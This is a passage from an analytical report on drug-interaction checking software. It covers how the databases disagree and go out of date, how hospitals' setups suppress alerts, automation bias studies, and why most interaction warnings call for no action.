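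But the advice also often differed. Micromedex recommended avoiding the combination or replacing one of the drugs for 25 of the 107 pairs, Lexicomp for 16 and Drugs.com for 14. All three gave that advice for just two pairs. The categories were again approximate, since "use with caution" in one database may mean much the same as "monitor" in another.

Publishers also differ in how cautious they are. In the multiple sclerosis study, the British reference Stockley's rated 37% of its interactions severe, while MediQ, a Swiss database, rated fewer than 1% of its own that highly. Coumau and colleagues found that Pharmavista, another Swiss database, tends to assume the worst when the mechanism is uncertain. It rated the heart drug dronedarone high-risk with anticoagulants, while Lexi-Interact rated it moderate and MediQ rated it low. The editors' sources disagreed about how strongly some drugs inhibit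 the enzymes that clear anticoagulants.

Sometimes the editors made different assumptions about how doctors prescribe. Taking two vitamin K antagonists, an older type of anticoagulant, together is dangerous. MediQ included such combinations, Pharmavista left them out as implausible, and Lexi-Interact treated them as part of switching from one drug to the other.

### Whether databases agree on what is dangerous

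These differences could mean that the databases are unreliable, or that editors agree about the dangerous interactions and differ over the marginal ones, which would matter much less.

Fung and colleagues' results support the more favourable interpretation. They tested the three commercial databases against a US government list of highly significant interactions. On the same prescriptions, each database would have produced 99.8–99.9% of the alerts that the list would have. Severity ratings also agreed in most cases, especially for contraindicated combinations.

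The other two comparisons had partly similar results. Kontsioti and colleagues found that interactions rated critical in one source were generally more likely to appear in the others, and that interactions with weak evidence were more likely to be missing. Coumau and colleagues measured agreement using kappa, a scale on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.40 for high-risk interactions but only about 0.05 for moderate and low-risk ones.

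However, a national list of highly significant interactions is an easy test, because it contains the dangers that editors are least likely to overlook. Counting alerts also gives the most weight to combinations that doctors prescribe often. Agreement falls quickly beyond that list. Of the 12,644 pairs that the BNF rated as severe, Micromedex gave one of its two highest ratings to 48% and the Thesaurus to 19%, although some of the missing pairs involve drugs that the other source does not cover.

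The Swiss databases agreed even less. Of the 275 anticoagulant interactions that at least one of them rated high-risk, all three gave that rating to only 12. Pharmavista was the only one to rate 109 of them high-risk, and its high-risk group includes combinations that it rules out only as a precaution. The higher kappa score for high-risk interactions is consistent with this because kappa also counts agreement that an interaction is not high-risk.

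Even if the databases agreed, they could all be wrong, because they draw on many of the same labels and articles. None of these comparisons checked the ratings against patient outcomes. But if one database lists a combination as one to avoid and another lists it as needing no action for the same patient, at least one of those recommendations is poor.

The second premise is therefore well supported for well-known interactions but much less certain for the rest. A model is likely to remember the well-known ones anyway, and for a rarely discussed pair, another database might well give a different answer.

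### Serious interactions that were missing

Every source in Kontsioti and colleagues' comparison lacked some important interactions. The BNF had no entry for the antidepressant bupropion with the attention deficit disorder drug methylphenidate, although both make seizures more likely. Micromedex did not list the antifungal voriconazole with tadalafil, an erectile dysfunction drug whose level voriconazole raises. The Thesaurus omitted niacin with statins, a combination that can cause the same muscle damage as clarithromycin with simvastatin. It also omitted the cancer drug sunitinib with the anti-sickness drug ondansetron, both of which can disturb heart rhythm.

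The researchers collected these data between 2018 and 2020, so the editors may have filled the gaps since. The examples show that a major reference can miss a plausible danger, but the researchers did not look for patients harmed as a result.

Kontsioti and colleagues suggest that commercial publishers may list too many interactions, rather than risk such omissions, to protect themselves against legal claims. Free sources can have larger gaps. *Evaluating drug-drug interaction information in NDF-RT and DrugBank* (Peters, Bahr and Bodenreider, 2015) tested these two public sources against a list of 360 critical interactions and found that each covered only about 60% of it. The figures are more than ten years old, but they are a reason for developers to be wary of choosing a database because it is free and easy to connect.

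### How long new findings take to appear

A new finding may have to pass from a study to a drug label and then to a database before it can produce a warning. *Drug interaction alerts are posing problems* (Pharmacist's Letter, 1997) reported that new drugs and newly recognised interactions took 5 to 12 months to reach pharmacy databases.

Publishers now release updates much more often. *The Gap in Electronic Drug Information Resources* (2018) cites a 2015 review in which Lexi-Interact was updated daily, Pharmavista monthly and Micromedex's checker every three months. The online BNF is updated monthly. Wolters Kluwer, which publishes Lexidrug, updates a drug's interactions at the same time as the rest of the drug's entry.

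Regulators can speed up or slow down this process. In 2017, the medical news service MDedge reported that the FDA had begun releasing safety changes to labels within days, whereas software companies had previously waited for a monthly release. After the agency lost staff in 2025, officials said its safety databases were being updated more slowly, according to MedShadow's *Mission critical update medication safety updates from the FDA delayed*. An alert about a joint supplement containing two undeclared drugs took two weeks to appear.

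Editors can release frequent updates without frequently reconsidering every entry. Merative's *Micromedex comprehensive evidence built upon robust editorial review methodologies* reports about 15,000 new medical articles a week, and most affect only a few entries. The BNF's editors aim to consider each recommendation for review every three to four years, although new evidence can prompt an earlier change.

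Interaction databases can keep an old severity rating for some time. The antidepressant paroxetine makes the painkiller tramadol less effective by blocking its conversion to a more active form. Together the two drugs can also cause serotonin syndrome, a dangerous excess of the chemical messenger serotonin. The BNF rated this interaction as severe by June 2018. The French Thesaurus still listed it in the lowest of four categories in September 2019, and its editors raised the rating by two levels in the 2020 update.

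A source can also stop being updated while people still use it. SPS warns NHS staff that a specialist checker for cancer drugs has had no updates since June 2022 and tells them not to rely on it alone. Cancer drugs that came on the market after that date would be missing. An assistant connected to such a checker would still receive answers in the same format, so the developer would have to monitor the date of the last update separately.

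Even sources that editors maintain can lack information about new drugs. Bogaard's team screens newly marketed drugs every month, but the first studies of a drug usually test it with only a few others. When a label lists the drugs in a class, the list also goes out of date as regulators approve new ones. Harrison and colleagues report that some readers may wrongly assume these lists are complete. *Potential Psychotropic and COVID-19 Drug Interactions* (2021) compared drug interaction sources during the pandemic and found that a few drugs were missing from reference books because the books are updated more slowly.

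### Supplements, recreational drugs and combinations of three or more

Coverage of supplements is uneven and harder to assess. St John's wort, a herbal remedy for low mood, speeds up the removal of many drugs from the body, and all three Swiss databases list its combination with anticoagulants as high-risk. But the specialist checker that SPS recommends for HIV drugs includes only some herbal products. Kontsioti and colleagues removed herbs, food and alcohol before they compared their sources, so their figures don't measure how well the sources cover these substances.

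Recreational drugs are a clearer gap. *Evaluation of drug information resources for interactions* (2020) collected 159 interactions between medicines and drugs of abuse from the literature and looked for them in seven references. Lexicomp did best, with entries for 43%. Micromedex had 18%, and one specialist reference on drug interactions had a single entry. An assistant that consulted any one of the seven would have found nothing for most of these combinations.

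The evidence behind an entry also underrepresents some patients. Drug makers don't routinely run interaction studies in children or older people, as Harrison and colleagues point out, so a rating may rest on results from healthier adults. Kidney disease or genetic make-up can also change the size of an interaction, and a record for two drugs may not account for either.

Combinations of three or more drugs are the hardest to cover. Ten medicines make 120 sets of three, and a thousand make about 166 million, far too many for any editor to review. Pharmaceutical Press' *How to use drug monographs to safely prescribe drugs in combination* (2026) explains that the BNF lists interactions only between pairs and does not try to include every pair with similar side effects. The BNF leaves prescribers to judge the cumulative risk. For example, paroxetine can worsen low sodium in older patients, and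 each additional drug with the same effect may increase the danger.

Small effects can also add up even when no single pair of drugs merits an entry. Micromedex generally leaves out weak enzyme inhibitors unless other evidence justifies including them. But two weak inhibitors of the same enzyme, taken together, could cause a worrying rise in the level of a third drug, and a checker that looks up drugs two at a time might return no warning.

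## Missed warnings and the trust placed in silence

A checker can show no warning for an interaction even when its database records it correctly. Hospitals and pharmacies buy the database, connect it to their own software and decide which warnings staff will see. A warning can disappear at any of these stages, so the third premise, that the check reaches the right answer, needs its own evidence.

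### Where a warning can get lost

Suppose the woman who takes Zocor goes into hospital and a doctor prescribes clarithromycin. The checker can warn about the pair only if simvastatin is on her list of medicines. It may be missing because she forgot to mention it or because it is in a record the checker doesn't read. Cornu, Phansalkar and colleagues (2018), in *High-priority and low-priority drug-drug interactions*, describe a hospital in Birmingham, England, that still prescribed most cancer drugs on paper. Its software therefore had no warnings for irinotecan, a cancer drug that is dangerous to combine with strong blockers of the enzyme CYP3A4.

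The software must also recognise each drug. At Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston, an alert reminded doctors to monitor the thyroid function of patients taking amiodarone, a heart drug that can damage the thyroid. The alert stopped working after amiodarone's internal code was changed in another system, according to *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* (2016), by Adam Wright and colleagues. ThinkReliability, a consultancy that studies the causes of failures, says the fault lasted from 2009 to February 2013.

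Many systems deliberately hide part of what the database contains. At a university hospital in Brussels, the software displayed an interaction only if it was in the top two of six severity levels and had been reported in the medical literature. Cornu and colleagues checked the software against 15 classes of interaction that US experts think every system should warn about. Over three years, the database could have produced 3,648 alerts for these classes, but the hospital's settings let through 215. Some of the hidden alerts may have been of little use, since a class can include combinations that need only monitoring. But a doctor who saw no alert could not tell whether the settings had hidden one.

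Hospitals can also change individual entries. *Comparing the effectiveness of a medication knowledge base product* (Co, Strasberg and colleagues, 2026) cites a health system that regraded some interactions from severe to moderate. If a hospital displays only severe interactions, the regraded ones no longer appear. In Boston, an alert about testing children for lead stopped working after someone changed its rule by mistake.

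A database update protects patients only once the hospital or pharmacy installs it, so a site can run on an old copy long after the publisher has added a drug interaction. Installing updates also carries risks. *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (Wright, Ai and colleagues, 2018) reports the same patterns of failure in different organisations and record systems. (Clinical decision support is software that gives clinicians warnings or advice about a patient while they work.) Problems arose with updates to codes, with software upgrades and when staff moved rules between computing environments.

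Other failures are software faults, such as the programming error behind one of the Boston cases. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes nine malfunctions that arose from how software records the way a patient takes a medicine, such as by mouth or on the skin. Some set off needless alerts, and others suppressed alerts that staff needed.

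Such malfunctions appear to be common. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions* also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee hospital software. Twenty-seven had seen similar malfunctions, and most reported at least one in the previous year. The survey was small and doesn't show how many patients missed a warning as a result. It probably undercounts the failures, because people complain about needless alerts but are unlikely to notice when one is missing.

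Even when one hospital finds a fault in its prescribing software, others may not hear of it. *Electronic prescribing and medicines administration*, a 2026 report by HSSIB, England's health safety investigators, found that hospitals rely on informal networks to share these safety problems. It also found that England has no core national safety standards for designing or buying the software.

### Tests with a fictitious patient

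Researchers at the University of Arizona measured how often computer systems in ordinary pharmacies fail to warn about drug interactions. Between December 2008 and November 2009, they visited 64 pharmacies and recorded how each system responded to the prescriptions of one fictitious patient. The patient's 18 medicines included 13 pairs with an important interaction, and the researchers also examined six pairs with none.

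Gamble's *Slipping Through the Cracks* reported that only 18 of the 64 systems (28%) got every pair right. The median sensitivity was 85%, or 11 of the 13 interactions, but the worst system caught only three. False alerts were rare. At least half the systems raised none, and no system flagged more than one of the six harmless pairs.

The figures also show how much a pharmacist could infer from the absence of a warning. A system with the median results would have given no warning for eight pairs, six of them harmless, so no warning would have been the correct result 75% of the time. For the worst system the figure was 38%. Silence is much more reliable in normal use because most pairs are harmless, but software that misses ten of 13 well-known interactions is a serious problem for a pharmacy whatever the mix of prescriptions.

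Hines, Saverno and colleagues (2011), in *Pharmacists' awareness of clinical decision support in pharmacy information systems*, found that pharmacists had only a limited awareness of what their decision support software could do. A pharmacist who doesn't know what the software checks can't tell whether the lack of a warning means it checked for a problem and found none.

Daniel Malone, one of the Arizona researchers, blamed the way drug databases evaluate interactions. An Australian test suggests that installation matters too. In *Quality of drug interaction alerts in prescribing and dispensing software*, Sweidan, Reeve and colleagues (2009) entered 20 important and 20 trivial interactions into nine systems that doctors and pharmacists commonly used. Three systems flagged fewer than 18 of the important interactions, while all five reference works the researchers consulted covered at least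 18.

Four of the Australian systems used the same database, MIMS DrugAlert Interactions, but their results differed widely. The researchers had set every adjustable system to show as many interactions as possible, so severity filters are unlikely to explain the differences. These more likely came from how each company built the database into its product, or from how recent its copy was.

Cornu and colleagues compared hospital systems in four countries, using data from 2009 to 2012, and found similar variation. Two systems in Boston had alerts for all 15 classes of interaction on the US experts' list, those in Birmingham and Seoul each had alerts for 11, and the one in Brussels had alerts for nine. Some of the gaps were not dangerous. Birmingham, for example, had no alert for the sleeping pill ramelteon because Britain had not licensed the drug.

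Within a class, a system might cover some pairs of drugs and omit others. Boston's inpatient system blocked doctors from prescribing simvastatin with clarithromycin. The Brussels system rated the pair as contraindicated, and the Seoul system showed a warning that doctors could override. The Birmingham system omitted the pair, although it included simvastatin with itraconazole, an antifungal that blocks the same enzyme. A doctor there who had learned to expect warnings about simvastatin would have had good reason to think the combination was safe when no warning appeared.

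### Simulated orders in American and English hospitals

The largest tests of installed software come from the Leapfrog Group, a US organisation that publishes hospital safety results. *National Trends in the Safety Performance of Electronic Health Record Systems* (Classen, Holmgren and colleagues, 2020) explains how its test works. A hospital enters invented patients into its live record system, with diagnoses and laboratory results. A clinician then orders medicines for them and notes every warning or block that appears. Most of the dangerous orders copy real cases in which a medicine injured or killed someone. To discourage hospitals from turning on every alert, the test includes safe orders and disqualifies hospitals that report too many warnings about them.

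Between 2009 and 2018, 2,314 hospitals took the test at least once. The average share of dangerous orders that produced a warning rose from 54% to 66%. Basic checks, which include drug interactions and allergies, improved from 70% to 86%. More advanced ones, such as whether a drug suits the patient's diagnosis or age, reached only 46%. Hospitals choose whether to take part, and those that do are probably more interested in safety than the rest, so the national average may be lower.

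Higher scores on the test seem to go with less harm to patients, although the test doesn't measure harm itself. Classen and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Leung and colleagues in which hospitals had about four fewer preventable drug injuries per 100 admissions for every 5% rise in score. This is a correlation, and hospitals with better software may also be safer in other ways.

These results don't show whether the warnings were missing from the database or were lost after the hospital installed it. Co and colleagues tried to find out by running the test on Medi-Span, a commercial drug database, before any hospital had altered it. They compared its score with those of the hospitals that used it in 2018.

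| Dangerous orders that produced a warning | Database as supplied | Average hospital |
|---|---|---|
| All types | 94% | 66% |
| Drug interactions | 100% | 78% |
| Potentially fatal orders | 100% | 81% |
| Drug unsuited to the patient's diagnosis | 100% | 36% |
| Wrong route, such as an injection in the wrong place | 50% | 95% |

The database contained every interaction in the test, yet the average hospital warned about fewer than four in five. Individual hospitals warned about anywhere from 0% to 100% of them, so some had apparently switched the alerts off or had a fault. The brand of record software explained only about 0.1% of the differences in overall score. Co and colleagues attributed the gap to how each hospital had set up the database.

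The comparison has some weaknesses. Two of the five researchers work for Medi-Span's publisher, and the database was tested on only one version of a test that varies slightly between hospitals. The database also had every alert turned on, which few clinicians would tolerate at work, so some of the missing warnings resulted from avoiding false alerts. But it is hard to see why a hospital would choose to lose a fifth of its warnings about potentially fatal orders.

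Local changes also helped. Hospitals did better than the database on wrong routes, partly because some had removed dangerous options from their menus. For example, some let doctors order the cancer drug vincristine only for injection into a vein, because injecting it into the fluid around the spine can kill the patient.

Newer results show that the variation persists. Nearly 3,000 hospitals took the test in 2024. In one group of 16 hospitals with the same record software and the same database, scores ranged from 26% to 89%. In another group of 17, they ranged from 69% to 93%.

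English hospitals show the same pattern. In *A simulation study to quantitatively assess the performance of electronic prescribing systems*, Klein, Tsanas and colleagues (2025) asked 68 pharmacists from 45 NHS trusts, which run public hospitals, to try risky prescriptions on their own systems. Results varied considerably even between trusts that used the same software.

A developer who connects an AI assistant to a drug database has to match drug names, choose a severity threshold and install updates, much as a hospital does when it installs one. A good score for the database alone is therefore weak evidence of how many interactions the assistant will report. Testing the whole system with drug pairs known to be dangerous would give better evidence.

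### What the Chicago Tribune found at the counter

Software tests can't show whether a warning reaches the patient. In 2016 the *Chicago Tribune* tested that directly, using a method described in CJR's *How The Chicago Tribune used ‘rock-solid science’ to shake up pharmacies* (2017). A doctor wrote prescriptions for pairs of drugs that are dangerous together. Fifteen reporters took the prescriptions to 255 pharmacies in and around Illinois and noted whether the pharmacist mentioned the danger. They used their real names and answered questions truthfully, but did not say they were journalists.

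The reporters got no adequate warning at 52% of the pharmacies. Among the chains, CVS failed to warn them adequately 63% of the time and Walgreens almost a third of the time, according to ProPublica. Independent pharmacies did worst, failing 72% of the time, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Chicago pharmacies often sell risky drug combinations without warning customers*. In 1996, reporters from *U.S. News & World Report* ran a similar test in seven cities, and well over half of pharmacies gave no warning, according to Picayune Item's *Don’t rely on pharmacies to catch drug interactions, part 1*.

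The Tribune's reporters recorded only what happened at the counter, so their result can't separate software failures from human ones. The computer may have displayed nothing, or it may have displayed a warning that a busy pharmacist dismissed, or read but did not pass on. The chains' responses don't settle the matter either, since CVS and Walmart promised both to train pharmacists and to update their alert systems, according to Consumerist's *Pharmacists Will Hand Over Drug Combinations That Could Kill You* (2016).

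If the software in the Tribune's pharmacies was about as good as the median system tested in Arizona, it would have flagged most dangerous drug pairs, and missing alerts could explain only a minority of the failures. This is only a guess, because the two tests used different drugs and took place about seven years apart. Checking this would require comparing what each pharmacist said with the pharmacy's log of alerts for the same sale.

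### How people read silence

People may check less carefully when they expect software to check for them. Automation bias is the habit of following a machine's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. It can lead to errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the software did not flag it, and errors of commission, in which someone acts on the software's wrong advice.

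Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, tested for both. They recruited 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree and gave each student nine invented patients, each with a list of medicines to prescribe. Every list contained one medicine that the patient should not have, because of an interaction or for another reason. A pharmacist judged one of the nine errors potentially lethal and five others serious.

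Each student worked through three patients without alerts, three with correct alerts and three with wrong ones. When the alerts were wrong, the software failed to warn about the dangerous medicine and warned about a safe one instead. Students could always open a standard drug reference with one click. The researchers told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally wrong, and that they should always check each alert against the reference.

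| Alerts | Missed the dangerous medicine | Left out the safe medicine |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

The students missed far fewer errors when the software gave correct alerts. When it failed to warn them, they missed more than they did with no software. The difference was 29 percentage points, even though they had the same reference and had just heard that the software made mistakes. Interrupting them or giving them longer lists had no clear effect.

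The design makes it hard to say how much of this was due to silence alone, because every missing alert came with a false alert about another medicine on the same list. A student who had just removed the falsely flagged medicine may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. A version with no alerts of either kind would have been a better test of silence. The participants were also students with little experience of prescribing, and no real patient could come to harm. Lyell and colleagues warn that rates in real clinics could be quite different.

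The results still don't mean that imperfect software does more harm than good. Suppose the students' behaviour stayed the same however often the software was right. If the software flagged a share q of the real errors, students would miss

8.3%·q + 77.8%·(1 − q)

of them. This is less than the 49.1% they missed without software whenever q is above about 41%. At 78%, the average hospital's score for interactions in Co and colleagues' comparison, students would miss about 24%, or half as many as without software.

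But the software would have failed to flag nearly three-quarters of those remaining mistakes, and for these it would have made the students less safe. Their behaviour would probably change too. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research in which people relied more heavily on highly accurate automation and became worse at noticing its failures. A better checker would miss fewer errors, but users would be less likely to catch each one it missed.

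Warning people about the problem doesn't seem to solve it. Lyell and colleagues report that training, prompts to verify, and practice with faulty systems have had little success. In some experiments, people looked at the information that showed the machine was wrong and followed the machine anyway.

Errors of commission are also well documented outside prescribing. *Black Box Warning*, an opinion article on language models in the treatment of infections, describes a study of computer readings that wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Clinicians accepted the wrong diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and patients received unnecessary treatment in 10%. The article predicts that language models will cause errors of both omission and commission.

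A false alert is easier to catch than a missing one because it contains a specific claim that a doctor can look up. Some of Lyell's students did so and rightly overrode the alert. A missing alert gives no hint of where to look, so a doctor who wanted to guard against one would have to check every pair, which is the work the software was supposed to save.

A case from England shows how serious a missed warning can be. The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Electronic patient records pose risk to safety, watchdog warns* describes a four-year-old girl who needed 1,520 units of a blood thinner twice a day. Staff mistakenly prescribed 15,000 units, and the software did not identify the error. She received five wrong doses, which contributed to bleeding around her brain, according to Clinical Services Journal's *Review highlights ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems*. The case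 involved a dosing error rather than a drug interaction, and nobody can say whether staff would have checked the dose more carefully without the software.

### Three meanings of "no interaction found"

One of Lyell's students overrode a false alert and explained, "There is not any interaction listed on the drug information." The student was right, but was now trusting the lack of a listing instead of the alert. How far a missing listing can be trusted depends on which of three things has happened.

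A database may show no warning because its editors have studied the drug pair and decided that it needs none, as the Dutch team provisionally did with quinidine and fexofenadine. This is good evidence that the pair is safe for most patients, though perhaps not for someone who has kidney disease or takes an unusually high dose.

In some cases, no editor has assessed the pair, perhaps because one of the drugs is new or is a supplement that the database doesn't cover. Then the message gives no information about safety. Users often can't tell such a pair from one that was assessed and passed, because some publishers, including Micromedex's, leave out negative results.

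Sometimes there is no warning because the check missed the pair of medicines. A medicine was missing from the list, a name didn't match, or the alert was broken. In other cases, no one ran a check at all. In *Evaluation of community pharmacists' knowledge and real-world practices in drug interaction management*, a survey of 356 pharmacists, only 52% said they always checked for interactions before dispensing, although 72% believed current systems greatly reduce the risk. A customer who gets no warning may reasonably assume someone has checked.

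A severity filter creates a related problem, because the software finds a record and then withholds it. The Brussels database had a level for interactions that need no action, and separate labels for those that were unlikely to occur and those on which the editors could make no statement. This was much of the information needed to tell a reassuring result from an empty one, but the hospital's settings hid it. Doctors saw the same blank screen for all of these pairs as for a contraindicated pair whose interaction the editors expected but no one had yet reported.

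The difference matters even when the database is good. In the earlier example, 2% of the 1,000 drug pairs pose a real problem. If the checker looks up a pair and gives no warning, the chance of a problem falls to about 0.2% (2 in 884). If it fails to recognise "Zocor" and skips the pair, the chance is still 2%, but the user may see the same message.

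## False alerts and why most warnings call for no action

A false alert is a warning from a checker that calls for no change in the patient's care, either because the database entry lacks good evidence or because the entry is sound but does not apply to this patient. The fourth premise, that the warning applies to this patient, usually fails. In most studies where experts reviewed warnings one by one, they judged that between 3% and 16% called for action.

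### Entries without evidence and entries that do not apply

*Customization of Drug Interaction Software* (Pharmacy Times, 2011), by two professors of pharmacy, discusses a hospital study that counted more than 1,100 possible drug interactions, some of which had little basis. The list included atorvastatin with clopidogrel, a drug that prevents blood clots, although research had shown that the two do not interact. It also included several drugs paired with the antibiotic metronidazole, on the assumption that metronidazole blocks the enzyme CYP3A4. According to the article, metronidazole does not appear to block this enzyme.

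The same list contained aspirin with clopidogrel. Both drugs stop blood platelets from clumping, so the combination does make bleeding more likely, and the entry is correct. But doctors often prescribe them together on purpose, for example after placing a stent to hold open a heart artery, because a clot in the stent could kill the patient. According to Pharmacy Times, nearly everyone who takes clopidogrel also takes aspirin. A doctor who has just chosen the combination learns nothing from a warning about it.

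*Clinical–pharmaceutical assessment of medication CDSS alerts* (Bauer, Busse and colleagues, 2025) measured how common each fault was at a German university hospital. Pharmacists reviewed every alert the software rated severe and every warning about duplicate prescriptions for 160 patients, 647 alerts in total. They judged the content of 112 alerts (17%) to be wrong or poorly supported. Another 430 (66%) had sound content but did not matter for the patient, and the remaining 105 (16%) were both sound and relevant. About four in five false alerts were therefore sound entries that did not apply. The alerts also covered allergies and kidney function, so the split may differ for drug interactions alone.

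One group of poorly supported alerts warned about dangerous potassium levels when a patient on certain heart or blood pressure drugs also took a laxative that contains very little potassium. An editor could delete that entry without harming anyone. The pharmacists dismissed the warning about taking the blood pressure drug candesartan with spironolactone if the patient's potassium was normal, but both drugs can raise potassium, so deleting that entry would remove a warning that other patients need.

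### How rare problems produce false alerts

A checker's positive predictive value depends on how common real problems are as well as on its sensitivity and specificity:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × base rate) ÷ [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

The base rate is the share of all cases that pose a real problem. The top line of the formula is the share of cases that get a correct warning, and the bottom line is the share that get any warning. For the earlier example of 1,000 drug pairs, the formula gives 0.018 ÷ (0.018 + 0.098), so about 16% of warnings are correct.

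The alert rates that Fung and colleagues found for three commercial databases show how much the base rate matters. Suppose, for illustration, that 5 of every 1,000 prescriptions need changing, that every database catches all 5, and that each alert concerns a different prescription. These assumptions do not come from the study.

| Database | Alerts per 1,000 prescriptions | Correct (assumed) | False | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
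|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Databank | 25 | 5 | 20 | 98% | 20% |
| Multum | 84 | 5 | 79 | 92% | 6% |
| Micromedex | 145 | 5 | 140 | 86% | 3.4% |

In this example, Micromedex raises no alert for 86% of harmless prescriptions, yet 28 of every 29 warnings are false. Better prescribing would increase the share of warnings that are false. If doctors avoided four of the five mistakes, First Databank would still raise about 20 false alerts, and only about 5% of its warnings would be correct.

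Assuming that every database catches every problem favours the one with the shortest list. If First Databank caught only four of the five problems, a hospital that switched to Micromedex would find one more problem per 1,000 prescriptions but also get 119 more false alerts.

An assumed rate of 5 per 1,000 is realistic for some hospitals. In *Contextualized Drug-Drug Interaction Management Improves Clinical Utility* (2022), Wasylewicz, van de Burgt and colleagues report that pharmacy staff intervened in 4 of every 1,000 medication orders for hospital patients.

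### One hundred patients in Zurich

Fritz, Ceschi and colleagues (2012), in *Comparative evaluation of three clinical decision support systems*, checked the medicines of 100 inpatients at University Hospital Zurich with three systems. Many of the patients were seriously ill, and half took eight drugs or more. At least one junior and one senior clinical pharmacologist compared the alerts with each patient's records. They contacted the ward only if they thought the treatment needed changing, which was the case for 33 interactions. Doctors changed 19 prescriptions.

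| | Pharmavista | DrugReax (Micromedex) | TheraOpt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts | 53 | 362 | 328 |
| Alerts that experts judged relevant | 3 (5.7%) | 29 (8.0%) | 25 (7.6%) |
| Alerts followed by a changed prescription | 3 | 17 | 13 |
| Share of the 33 relevant interactions found | 9% | 88% | 76% |

The changes add up to more than 19 because several systems could flag the same problem. Pharmavista did badly largely because it could not check more than eight drugs at a time, which ruled out 42 of the patients. For the rest, the three systems raised 53, 75 and 56 alerts.

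The experts found 33 real problems in 892 prescriptions on these wards, or 37 per 1,000, more than seven times the rate assumed above. But DrugReax raised about 406 alerts per 1,000 prescriptions, so more than nine in ten alerts were still false.

The pharmacologists recorded why they dismissed alerts that a system rated severe. Five of these alerts concerned cyclosporine, which prevents transplant rejection, but blood tests showed that doctors had already adjusted the dose correctly. Other patients took several drugs that promote bleeding, each for a good medical reason. Some patients took several drugs that raise potassium, but their potassium was normal and stable.

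Showing only severe alerts would have removed many false ones, but also much of the benefit. TheraOpt rated 11 alerts as severe and the experts agreed with six, but those six were only 18% of the relevant interactions. DrugReax's severe alerts included 52% of the relevant interactions. Three patients had an injury or treatment failure that an interaction may have caused, and neither system had rated any of those interactions severe. One of these patients took the antibiotic ciprofloxacin with calcium, which can block the drug's absorption, and developed a serious infection.

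Fritz and colleagues point out that there is no agreed standard for clinical relevance, so the experts may have dismissed some alerts that mattered. They also chose which alerts the doctors heard about, so the number of changed prescriptions partly reflects their judgement.

### Other studies that judged alerts one by one

A study of older patients at two Swedish primary care centres reached a similar figure. Tukukino, Parodi López and colleagues (2022), in *Drug interaction alerts in older primary care patients*, had two physicians review 405 interaction alerts for 274 patients. They thought that 35 alerts (9%) justified further action before the next regular visit. The proportion rose with the database's own rating:

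| Rating in the Swedish database | Alerts | Action justified |
|---|---|---|
| B: relevance uncertain or variable | 199 | 0 |
| C: manageable by changing the dose or the timing | 197 | 31 (16%) |
| D: avoid the combination | 9 | 4 (44%) |

Many of the other alerts described a real risk that someone was already managing. For example, the database warned about 12 patients who were taking both calcium and alendronate, a bone-strengthening drug that calcium keeps the body from absorbing. Nine of them already had instructions to take the two at different times. All 20 C-rated alerts about the blood thinner warfarin were for patients who were already having regular blood tests.

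An earlier warning may have prompted some of these precautions, since the doctors had been seeing the same alerts in their own software. Tukukino and colleagues stress that they did not study the effect of alerts when a patient first starts a drug. An alert can be useful the first time and false at every later visit, because the software has no record that anyone dealt with it. A low percentage therefore does not prove that the entries were worthless.

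The two physicians initially agreed on 86% of the alerts, but they would often have agreed by chance because most alerts were easy to dismiss. Their kappa score, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.44, so experts can agree that most alerts are false and still disagree about which ones.

The result also depends on whether an alert counts as relevant when it concerns a genuine risk but requires no action. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (2026) evaluated software that helps pharmacists review prescriptions. Reviewers judged 78–92% of its alerts clinically relevant, but at the three sites with more than a handful of alerts, pharmacists intervened in only 14–27% of cases.

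Even the most severe alerts are often false. *Overall performance of a drug–drug interaction clinical decision support system* examined 38,409 very severe alerts at a large teaching hospital. Pharmacists reviewed some of the alerts that doctors had dismissed and recommended a change in only 3.2% of cases. That figure leaves out the alerts doctors accepted, so it understates the value of the whole set. Half of the alerts were for one kind of combination, a newer anticoagulant with a heparin injection. The study attributes false alerts partly to a screening period that was too broad, which could make two drugs appear to overlap when a patient was only switching from one to the other.

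Other researchers have estimated harm directly. Weingart, Simchowitz, Padolsky and colleagues (2009) studied electronic prescribing by 2,321 clinicians in Massachusetts. An expert panel estimated that it took 331 alerts to prevent one drug injury, and more than half of the prevented injuries were minor. *Clinically Inconsequential Alerts* (Genco, Forster and Flaten, 2016) reports more than 123 unnecessary opioid alerts in an emergency department for each injury prevented. *Comparison of Overridden Medication-related Clinical Decision Support in the Intensive Care Unit* (Wong, Wright and colleagues, 2017) reports no harm in 43 cases where clinicians dismissed a warning about a contraindicated drug pair. With so few cases, the true rate of harm could be as high as about 7%.

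### The facts that decide whether a warning applies

Doctors and pharmacists know many of the causes of false alerts. In a survey reported in *Drug interaction alerts in software* (Yu, Sweidan and colleagues, 2011), Australian GPs and pharmacists wrote more than 100 complaints about irrelevant or minor alerts. They objected to warnings about creams and inhalers that do not interact, about drugs the patient had stopped taking, and about whole drug classes when only some drugs in the class interact. Only about a fifth of those invited replied, and people with complaints may have been more likely to reply.

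The facts that decide relevance are mostly ordinary ones:

| Fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Dose | Atorvastatin with clarithromycin is much less of a concern at 20 mg a day or less |
| Route | A cream may put too little of the drug into the blood to interact |
| Timing | Calcium does not block alendronate if the patient takes them far enough apart |
| Kidney function | The Zurich experts supported a limit of 10 mg of simvastatin in severe kidney disease, for a patient who was taking 40 mg |
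| Laboratory values | Normal potassium makes a warning about candesartan with spironolactone less pressing |
| Tolerance so far | Three Swedish patients on simvastatin and warfarin had a stable warfarin dose and regular blood tests |

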